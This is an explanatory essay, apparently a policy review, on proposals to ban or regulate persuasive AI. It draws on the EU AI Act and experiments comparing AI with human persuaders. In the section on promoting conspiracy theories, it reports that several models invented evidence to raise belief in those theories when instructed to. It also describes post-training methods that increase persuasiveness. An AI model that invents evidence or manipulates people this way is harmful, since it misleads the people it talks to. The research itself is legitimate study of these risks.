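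Bard's most distinctive argument concerns ethics review boards, which must approve everything researchers show to potential participants. A board can't read an AI system's conversations in advance, as it would a leaflet, because the system adapts them to each person. The system might appear to one person as a famous scientist and to another as a film star, or copy the mannerisms of someone the participant trusts. Bard argues that no board would allow a human recruiter to do anything similar.

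The proposal would also exclude some helpful persuasion. Someone who has misunderstood a trial's risks might learn more from a chatbot that explains them patiently than from a long consent form, and might then sensibly decide to join. Researchers could still use a chatbot that only answers questions, but its answers might persuade people too. A review board could reduce this problem by approving a fixed set of answers, though this would make the chatbot less useful. Given the pressure to recruit, that seems a reasonable trade-off.

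### Does the EU ban miss the real problem?

Cohen criticised a draft of the AI Act that covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Cohen argued that the draft focused on hidden content when what matters is hidden intention. For example, a tobacco company might pay influencers to include cigarettes in their posts, and teenagers who see the cigarettes may not realise that someone is trying to sell to them. Cohen also objected to treating only some groups as vulnerable, since AI can find weaknesses in people outside those groups.

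Lawmakers have since fixed much of this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the final text of Article 5(1)(a) is broader than the draft and applies even when no one intends to manipulate. It now covers manipulative and deceptive techniques that people can perceive. The Commission also accepts that Article 5(1)(a) can protect people outside the listed groups when a system exploits their particular weaknesses.

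A University of Ottawa dissertation argues that the ban leaves out conduct it should cover. Exploiting loneliness, for example, can escape it. The Commission excludes loneliness from Article 5(1)(b) because anyone can be lonely. If a companion app exploits a lonely adult, a regulator must therefore use Article 5(1)(a) and show that the app appreciably impaired the person's ability to decide. Yet loneliness is probably the weakness companion apps are best placed to exploit. Lawmakers could add it to the list in Article 5(1)(b), but they would then need a way to distinguish exploiting a lonely person from keeping them company.

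### Proving significant harm

Slow psychological harm is hard to trace to a chatbot, and Article 5 does not make it easier. The Commission acknowledges that such harm is hard to measure, and the ban does not cover harm from outside causes that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee.

Supporters can reply that a regulator does not have to wait for harm or prove that it happened, because a reasonable likelihood of harm is enough. The regulator can ask what harm the company should have foreseen and what the company did to prevent it. If a company's own tests showed that its companion app talks users out of seeing their friends, and the company released it anyway, a regulator would have a fairly good case without tracing any one person's depression to the app.

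Lawmakers could also remove the harm requirement. The newest addition to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026, prohibits AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and it does not require proof of significant harm (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). But that ban covers a specific act. Without a harm requirement, the general ban on manipulation would probably cover the washing machine adviser, and perhaps also a fitness app that makes users feel a little guilty for skipping a run. A €35 million fine would be absurd for the fitness app. Lower fines for less harmful manipulation would be more sensible than a single threshold.

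### Accurate arguments that nobody can answer

Supporters of a capability ban also object that a system could use accurate facts to win every argument it entered without breaking Article 5.

Defenders of practice bans mostly accept that these bans would still allow persuasion by good evidence, since they see no harm in it. They can add that accurate statements can also be used to manipulate. The Court of Justice has held in consumer law that even correct information can mislead people if a company presents it in a way that distorts their decision. For example, a chatbot might overwhelm a customer with two hundred true statements about a pension until she gives up and signs. A regulator could treat this as manipulation, because lawful persuasion is supposed to leave people able to evaluate what they hear. If the chatbot instead gave her the ten most important facts, including those against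 the pension, she would have no grounds for complaint.

This reply works for the individual customer but does not address unequal power, because a rule against manipulation would not stop the few owners of the best systems from winning too many arguments honestly. People who worry mainly about that need a further measure besides a practice ban, such as wider access to the systems.

### Labels and what they change

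The mildest rule requires only disclosure. The AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. It also requires labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest. Texas requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* mentions two labelling bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023, neither of which passed.

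Labels might protect people if readers became more cautious on learning that AI had written a message. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers randomly told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this shift, although 92% of the people who saw one believed it.

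The study used short written messages, so it does not show how labels affect someone who talks to a chatbot every day for months. Still, the result makes sense if the messages persuaded people through their reasons, because a good argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. In that case, the label informed readers as intended, and they reasonably went on judging the argument. But a government that expects such labels to make AI less persuasive will probably be disappointed.

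Labels can also backfire. The Debrief reports on a later study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. Labelling might therefore reduce trust in a health service that gives accurate advice and help a false cure spread. This result does not contradict that of Gallegos and colleagues, who measured views on policy rather than the credibility of information. Together, the two results make it hard to defend AI labels as a protection against persuasion, though people may still have a right to know what they are talking to.

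These experiments tested labels about AI authorship, which is often not what people most need to know. The man buying a washing machine already knows he is talking to a chatbot, but he doesn't know that a manufacturer is paying for the recommendation. A label that disclosed the payment would give him a reason to discount the advice. But the Commission warns that a system can break Article 5 despite disclosure. For example, a companion chatbot can truthfully tell a lonely user that it is an AI and that its maker profits when he stays, and still make him feel too guilty to log off.

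## The case against a ban: the value of persuasion and the cost to innovation

Opponents of a new ban think it would keep people from hearing good arguments as well as bad ones. They object most to a capability ban because it could outlaw a chatbot merely for convincing its users, even if it tells the truth and leaves them free to think. Some of their arguments also apply to a vaguely worded practice ban.

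### Free persuasion

A democracy settles most disputes by letting people try to convince one another. The government is a party to many of these disputes, so opponents argue that it should not have the power to outlaw speech for being too convincing:

1. Governments are sometimes wrong.
2. Citizens correct them by persuading other citizens.
3. A rule against very convincing speech restricts the best arguments most, including the best arguments that the government is wrong.
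4. So the rule makes a society slower to find its mistakes.

Suppose a health ministry has approved a drug that damages the kidneys. A retired pharmacist spots the pattern in published trial data, but she writes badly and nobody reads her work. A very persuasive AI system could help her explain it to every journalist and legislator in the country. A ban would leave her to rely on her own writing, while the ministry would still have its press office.

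Supporters of a ban can answer that it would restrict AI systems without restricting opinions. People could still publish their views, and a regulator could measure a system's average persuasive ability whichever side it argued. This would prevent the most direct censorship, but officials would still choose the test topics and the exemptions. A government that exempted only its own vaccination campaign would gain an advantage without banning any opinion. An independent regulator and a rule against exemptions for the state would solve much of this problem.

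Listeners have an interest in free persuasion too. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should hear opposing views in their strongest form, from those who believe them, in order to know why their own view is right. A woman deciding whether to have a risky back operation wants the best case for surgery and the best case against it. A law that let her hear only mediocre arguments would treat her as unable to judge strong ones for herself.

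A patient deciding whether to have surgery wants to hear good arguments from both sides, which gives her no reason to oppose a rule against lying. If the hospital's chatbot argues brilliantly for surgery and nobody argues against it, she may end up worse informed than if she had read a plain leaflet from each side. Mill's argument is therefore strongest where people can easily find a rival adviser.

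### Why persuasive ability is hard to remove

Opponents also doubt that a developer could remove a system's persuasive ability without damaging its other abilities. To convince a pupil that a third is more than a quarter, a tutor has to understand fractions, explain them clearly and try again if the first explanation fails. A doctor needs similar skills to convince a frightened patient that a scan is safe. Lawmakers could exempt medicine and education, but people ask the same chatbot about homework, a rash and a referendum.

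Some sources of persuasive power seem separable from useful abilities such as teaching. The Athens proposal concerned persuasion that relies on behavioural targeting or psychological profiling, and a tutor can teach fractions without profiling the pupil. It therefore matters whether AI systems persuade mainly through knowledge of the subject or of the listener. Experiments on conspiracy theories provide evidence on this question and on whether AI persuasion benefits people.

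### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) started this line of work with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Some participants then talked for about eight minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to refute the evidence they had given. The control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

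Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the control group. A second experiment found a difference of 12.3 points. In the first experiment, the effect had not significantly faded after ten days or after two months. This challenges the view, which many psychologists had held, that conspiracy theories satisfy needs such as a desire for control, which would make facts nearly useless against them.

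Those figures come from the original paper, which contained errors. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in the journal Science in 2026, Phelan reports that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 include 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and still show a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

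To find out why the conversations work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants, all of whom believed a conspiracy theory. These are six of the eight versions:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard: the AI tries to persuade with evidence | 10.9 |
| The AI's instructions are to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
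| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants see the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

The experiment could not reliably detect differences from the standard version smaller than about six or seven points, so the small gaps in the table mean little. In the last row, though, the AI's effect was about two thirds smaller, even though it still told people that their theory was false and used more stories and appeals to empathy.

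The AI persuaded people about as well when it was told only to inform them, which supports the claim that persuasion is hard to separate from information. A developer who wanted to make it less persuasive on these subjects would probably have to make it less informative.

The second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, included a control group. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the conspiracy theory and by 1.4 points after one about an unrelated subject. A single tailored message lowered it by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not require a conversation. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which the effect also occurred when participants thought the AI was a human.

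Researchers have since tried the method on beliefs tied to politics and prejudice. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced belief in claims of fraud in the 2020 election among 1,802 Republicans, and that those who believed most strongly changed most. Arguments tailored to participants' values worked no better than those tailored to their claims. *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* (Rand) reports that talking with Claude 3.5 Sonnet weakened belief among 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Participants who had viewed Jews unfavourably came to view them more favourably.

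If tailoring a message to a person's values makes it only slightly more persuasive, a ban on psychological profiling would prevent little useful persuasion. It would also leave most of a system's persuasive power intact, so it would do little for people who support the ban because they fear that power.

Conversations with an AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even in the days after a shocking event, when the AI has fewer facts to offer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments. The first, with 472 participants, ran 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. The second, with 1,042, ran about a week after the activist Charlie Kirk was murdered in September 2025. Conversations with an AI reduced participants' belief in their own theories by about 7 points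 compared with an unrelated conversation. They reduced it by 5.6 points more than a plain list of the known facts did in the first experiment, and by 6.5 points more in the second. In the Trump case, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions.

These benefits have limits. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations do not make people lastingly better at telling true claims from false ones, so they may need help again with the next rumour. Follow-ups to the two assassination studies gave mixed results. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked with the AI about their theory were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the conversations did not significantly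 change conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church.

More importantly, the researchers had told the AI to argue against conspiracy theories. Someone else could give it the opposite instruction.

### Talking people into them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it.

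In the first experiment, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o did about the same in both directions. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the ordinary model presented invented evidence. In both experiments, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

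People could not reliably tell real evidence from invented evidence during a conversation, and false evidence can be as convincing as the truth. This undermines any case against a ban that relies on true arguments winning by themselves.

But simple instructions to the AI made a large difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points in promoting a theory, and still lowered belief by 11.0 points in arguing against one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it began to set out the facts. The AI could still mislead people with true statements, however. For example, it could mention that a government once lied about a secret programme and leave out that investigators found no sign of the one in question.

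The fourth experiment compared four leading models, which were allowed to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points.

GPT-5.2 is a strong persuader that largely refused to mislead people. A ban based only on how far a system can change minds would treat it much like Grok 4, which invented most of its evidence. This is a good objection to such a ban, but not to all new rules, since three of the four developers had released models that would promote conspiracy theories on request.

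### What a ban would cost innovation

Opponents also warn that companies would delay, weaken or never build some products. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this case against the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in a September 2026 statement. He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks are speculative, and that China will not stop developing AI just because the United States does (ITIF, 2026).

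The statement contains no figures and is directed at a much broader bill, which would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, according to the summary from Sanders and Casar. A ban on superhuman persuasion would not need such a pause, so Castro's claims have to be reassessed for the narrower ban.

**Lost benefits.** The conspiracy experiments are better evidence of benefit than anything in Castro's statement. In them, GPT-4 Turbo, which is far weaker than today's models, reduced conspiracy beliefs by a fifth. A ban would sacrifice only the benefits that permitted systems could not provide, so its supporters might conclude that society can have this one without superhuman persuaders. Whether it can depends on how "superhuman" is defined. Corrections of conspiracy theories usually have modest effects, especially on committed believers, so even GPT-4 Turbo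 might count as superhuman at this task.

Castro's complaint about speculative risks applies only partly to persuasion. The conspiracy experiments show that AI can spread false beliefs as well as correct them, but how much harm this does outside experiments remains speculative.

To comply with a ban, a company would have to pay for tests, lawyers and records. Suppose each test costs $100,000 and a company must test each of the ten updates it makes to its chatbot in a year. That $1 million would hardly matter to Google but might bankrupt a start-up with a budget of $3 million, so the law could protect the largest companies from competition. Lawmakers could avoid most of this problem by requiring tests only for the most capable models, whose developers already spend far more than $1 million on training.

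A developer cannot be sure in advance that an update will stay below a legal limit on persuasiveness. If the penalties are severe, the safe course is to stay well below the limit, perhaps by making the chatbot vaguer or having it refuse to discuss vaccines. ChatGPT is still available in the EU, where the AI Act already bans harmful manipulation. But this is only weak evidence against the concern, because the EU's ban is narrow and nobody can count the products that companies quietly dropped.

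The argument from foreign competition is much stronger against a ban on building persuasive systems than against a ban on releasing them. A ban on building them could put American developers behind Chinese ones, as Castro fears. A ban on releasing them in the United States would apply to Chinese companies too, and American companies could still sell theirs abroad, though the ban would be harder to enforce for models that anyone can download. China's draft rules on emotional manipulation by companion chatbots also show that it is willing to restrict some persuasive AI at home.

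### Resilience instead of a ban

Critics of a ban usually want governments to rely on existing laws and help people cope with persuasive AI. They have some international support. Forkast reports that in September 2026 all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against new AI-specific regulators and favor existing rules for each sector.

If a chatbot lies about an investment to get a widow's savings, prosecutors can use existing fraud law and do not need a new theory of persuasion. But fraud law mainly protects people from losing money or property. If a chatbot convinces a man that the moon landing was fake, he has lost neither, and he may never learn that he was misled.

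In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader case for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by technical progress. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. If so, society needs defences that still work when someone misuses a powerful system, and they call resilience the most neglected of these. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

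Resilience against persuasive AI could include teaching pupils to check surprising claims, funding independent journalism and giving people an AI adviser that works only for them. The woman considering back surgery could ask her own adviser to find what the hospital's chatbot had left out. Such an adviser would itself need to be good at explaining and persuading, so a capability ban might remove one of the better defences against manipulation.

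The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories give this idea some support. After the first experiment, the AI had a second conversation with the participants it had talked into a theory and corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts. Arguments against a conspiracy theory cut the share willing to post in favour of it by 24 percentage points, while arguments for a theory raised that share by 9 points at most. People may hesitate to repeat in public what a chatbot has just persuaded them to believe.

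These corrections took place under ideal conditions. The researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and immediately corrected what it had said. In ordinary life, people would have to suspect a problem and look for a second opinion themselves. Those who trust and like the first chatbot may be especially unlikely to do this, even though they may need a second opinion most.

Resilience may also come too late. A school system can take years to change what it teaches, while AI companies release new models every few months. Kapoor and his co-authors believe that institutions change slowly, which is reassuring about technologies that institutions must adopt before much happens. A hospital, for example, has to buy and approve an AI system before the system can change how surgeons work. But anyone with a phone can talk to a chatbot without an institution's approval, so slow institutions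 might delay the defences against persuasion more than the harm.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. Their position is compatible with a temporary restriction that has a fixed end date, provided the government uses the time to build the defences. Opponents still have reason to be wary, because a government that has not built the defences by the deadline will be tempted to extend the ban.

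## How persuasive language models are in controlled experiments

Whether society needs a ban or better defences depends partly on how persuasive AI systems already are. The most demanding test so far is a series of four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. In 18,978 typed conversations, human and AI persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people. The AI systems were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a model or a human.

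### The human opponents

AI could easily beat people who have no experience of persuasion and no reason to try hard, so the researchers looked for skilled opponents and paid them to win. They held a tournament in which 1,154 members of the British public spent three weeks competing to change strangers' minds, and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions.

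The debaters chose the policy statements they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Like the tournament winners, they competed for a top prize of £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation. The bonus was larger the more persuasive they were compared with AI.

After the debaters lost, 43 of them came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, check how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. The researchers also hired canvassers from a fundraising firm.

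| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, with feedback | 9.7 | 4.1 |
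| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only about a point, which could be chance. The 4.6 in the table compares them with AI's average over three experiments. They had trailed the AI systems in their own experiment by 6.0 points, so the gap narrowed somewhat.

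AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among people who at first opposed the statement they discussed, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

Group averages could hide a few individuals who were more persuasive than the AI, so the researchers made 318 separate estimates, one for each persuader in the first two experiments and a second for each coached debater. None exceeded the AI's effect of 13.9 points, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9. Many persuaders held only about ten conversations, so the researchers pulled each estimate towards the group's average to avoid mistaking luck for skill. This adjustment makes an exceptionally persuasive person harder to detect, but even without it, only three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than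 the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance. The results therefore show no sign that anyone tested could beat the AI, though experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

### Slowing the AI down

The AI systems had an advantage in speed and length. They wrote replies of 294 words on average in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore made some of the AI systems write at human speed and length, with a typical delay of 92 seconds and about 55 words per reply.

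The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. This suggests that the AI won by making more arguments in the time available, and that its individual messages were no better than a coached champion's.

The tie is only partly reassuring, because a company would have no reason to slow its system down unless a law required it. Even a slowed system would match some of the world's best debaters while talking to thousands of people at once.

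### Canvassers and charity donations

In the third experiment, AI outperformed 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour. Canvassers persuade strangers for a living, which may be better training for the task than elite debaters' practice at winning arguments in front of judges.

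The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to donate money. Its 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

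Hackenburg and colleagues point out several limits. The participants had volunteered for online surveys, and giving up a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice. They talked with strangers rather than people they already trusted, such as a friend or family doctor. The conversations were typed, which may suit a language model better than a canvasser, although the researchers cite other studies in which video made political messages only slightly more persuasive than text. Most of the effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again months later.

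The chat software also limited the human persuaders. To keep AI-written text out of their messages, it stopped them from pasting anything in or typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner with a file of prepared answers could respond much faster. Since speed and length seem to account for AI's lead over the best debaters, having such a file might reduce that lead.

### Earlier comparisons gave mixed results

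In 2025, one could reasonably have concluded from the research that AI and humans persuade about equally well. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, political party and a few similar details.

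When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than after an ordinary debate between humans. If the odds in an ordinary debate were 1 to 1, for example, they would rise to 1.81 to 1, a chance of about 64%. GPT-4 did not significantly outperform human debaters without these details.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in a quiz. Participants earned money for correct answers, while Claude or a human, who was paid for succeeding, tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Participants chose the suggested answer 67.5% of the time when Claude was the persuader and 59.9% of the time when a human was. Claude's advantage was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%)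 than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). It shrank as the quiz went on, apparently because participants noticed that their adviser was unreliable.

A third approach compares a conversation with a political advertisement. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the average shift at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking with the AI that supported her. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025)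 describes that 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in 2016 and 2020. But the effects of those advertisements were measured in older experiments with other participants.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by researchers at Yale University, compared conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds in a single experiment. It found no evidence that the conversations were more persuasive. By August 2025 the result was different. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four newer models on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Conversations raised the share in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and a video raised it by 13.5. These figures count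 people who came to support the policy, so they will look larger than average movements along a scale. A conversation also takes much longer than a short video, so the results compare two campaign methods more than they compare AI and human skill.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found insufficient evidence of any overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. The estimated difference was 0.02 in Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between AI and humans by how widely people's responses vary. Researchers conventionally call a *g* of 0.2 a small effect.

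| Study | AI persuader | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 without personal details | Human debaters | No significant difference |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 with personal details | Human debaters without them | 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human persuaders | AI's answer chosen 7.6 points more often |
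| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Campaign videos | No significant difference |
| Lin and colleagues | Several models | Candidate support before and after, with AI for either side | Shift of 2 to 3 points in the US |
| Hölbling and colleagues | GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Humans in seven studies | *g* = 0.02, not significant |
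| Chen and colleagues | Four models from 2025 | Campaign video on immigration | 20.3 against 13.5 points more support |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Leading models from 2025 and 2026 | Elite debaters | AI ahead by 4.6 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The same kind of models, slowed down | Coached debaters | 0.0 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Professional canvassers | 14.7 pence more given per £1 |

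### Why the meta-analysis and the 2026 results can both be right

The meta-analysis mostly covers older models. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, about five months before the experiments with debaters began. Five of the 12 estimates used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AI matched campaign videos in the first Yale study and beat one in the second, which suggests that newer models made a difference. But the two studies did not use exactly the same issues and videos, so better models may not fully explain the change.

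The format of an experiment also affects how well AI does against humans. Seven of the 12 estimates compared single written messages, most of them under 200 words. At that length, a human has as much room as a model and can spend hours on the message. Even in the live debates with GPT-4, Salvi and colleagues told the model to write only one or two sentences at each stage. The 2026 experiments let AI use its speed, and its lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers removed that advantage. This fits well with the meta-analysis, which mostly measured AI in settings where speed didn't help.

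*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message. The larger GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in a conversation.

An average close to zero can also hide large differences between studies. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that these differences, rather than chance, explained about three quarters of the variation in their results. Their 12 estimates include the quiz, where AI did better. When they accounted for the model, the subject and the format together, AI appeared to have an advantage in live conversation, but they warned that seven studies were too few to be confident.

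### Model size and post-training

If persuasive ability came mainly from a model's size, only the richest companies could build the most persuasive systems. In the Science study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the effect of size by having 76,977 British participants each talk with one of 19 models, in conversations that together covered 707 political issues. They measured size by the computing used in a model's main training. A tenfold increase in that computing raised the persuasive effect by about 1.6 points.

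Post-training, the further training a model receives after its initial training, could matter more than scale. The researchers compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which were thought to be the same size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than the study predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing. It was also more persuasive than Grok 3, which was probably much larger.

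The researchers then tried two kinds of post-training meant to make models more persuasive. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment had no significant effect. The other method used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction, much as Burtell and Woodside had imagined in 2023.

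This selection method increased the persuasive effect of the open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, by an average of 2.3 points. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' preprint of the study, it raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o. Across the study, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

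A campaign group with little money could make a small model considerably more persuasive if it had the conversations to train on. This weakens one premise of the argument about unequal power, that only a few companies and governments will control the best persuaders. Large companies may still keep a lead because their models were more persuasive to begin with, though the selection method added only about 0.6 points to them.

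More capable models also seem to be more persuasive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong correlation between a model's overall capability and its success in changing opinions on nine controversial topics. Weaker models more often backfired, making people surer of their original view. The relationship is less clear among the best models. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive of four leading models and Grok 4 the least, although Grok 4 had done well on a difficult test of expert knowledge. A developer therefore cannot infer how persuasive a new model will be from its size or its scores on other tests.

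### Information density

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instructed their models to use one of eight strategies. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked worse than this basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience.

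The researchers attributed this to information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, so a chatbot arguing for a congestion charge might gain about three points by adding ten claims about traffic, pollution and bus times.

The 2026 experiments support this explanation. AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Slowing them also lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered ratings of how well understood they felt by only about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect.

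Liu and colleagues suggested another explanation for AI's success in the quiz, that Claude wrote with more conviction than humans did. Conviction does not seem to explain AI's lead over the debaters, because AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders in those experiments, and controlling for such language did not reduce its advantage.

New facts presumably matter most to people who know little about an issue, and the voter experiments fit this account. Most Americans already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris, and the AI moved them by only a few points. It shifted opinion by more than 10 points on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that AI's lead over humans was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue.

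But the number of claims cannot fully explain persuasiveness. After coaching, the debaters made only about five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the slowed AI, and still tied with it. They must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing better arguments.

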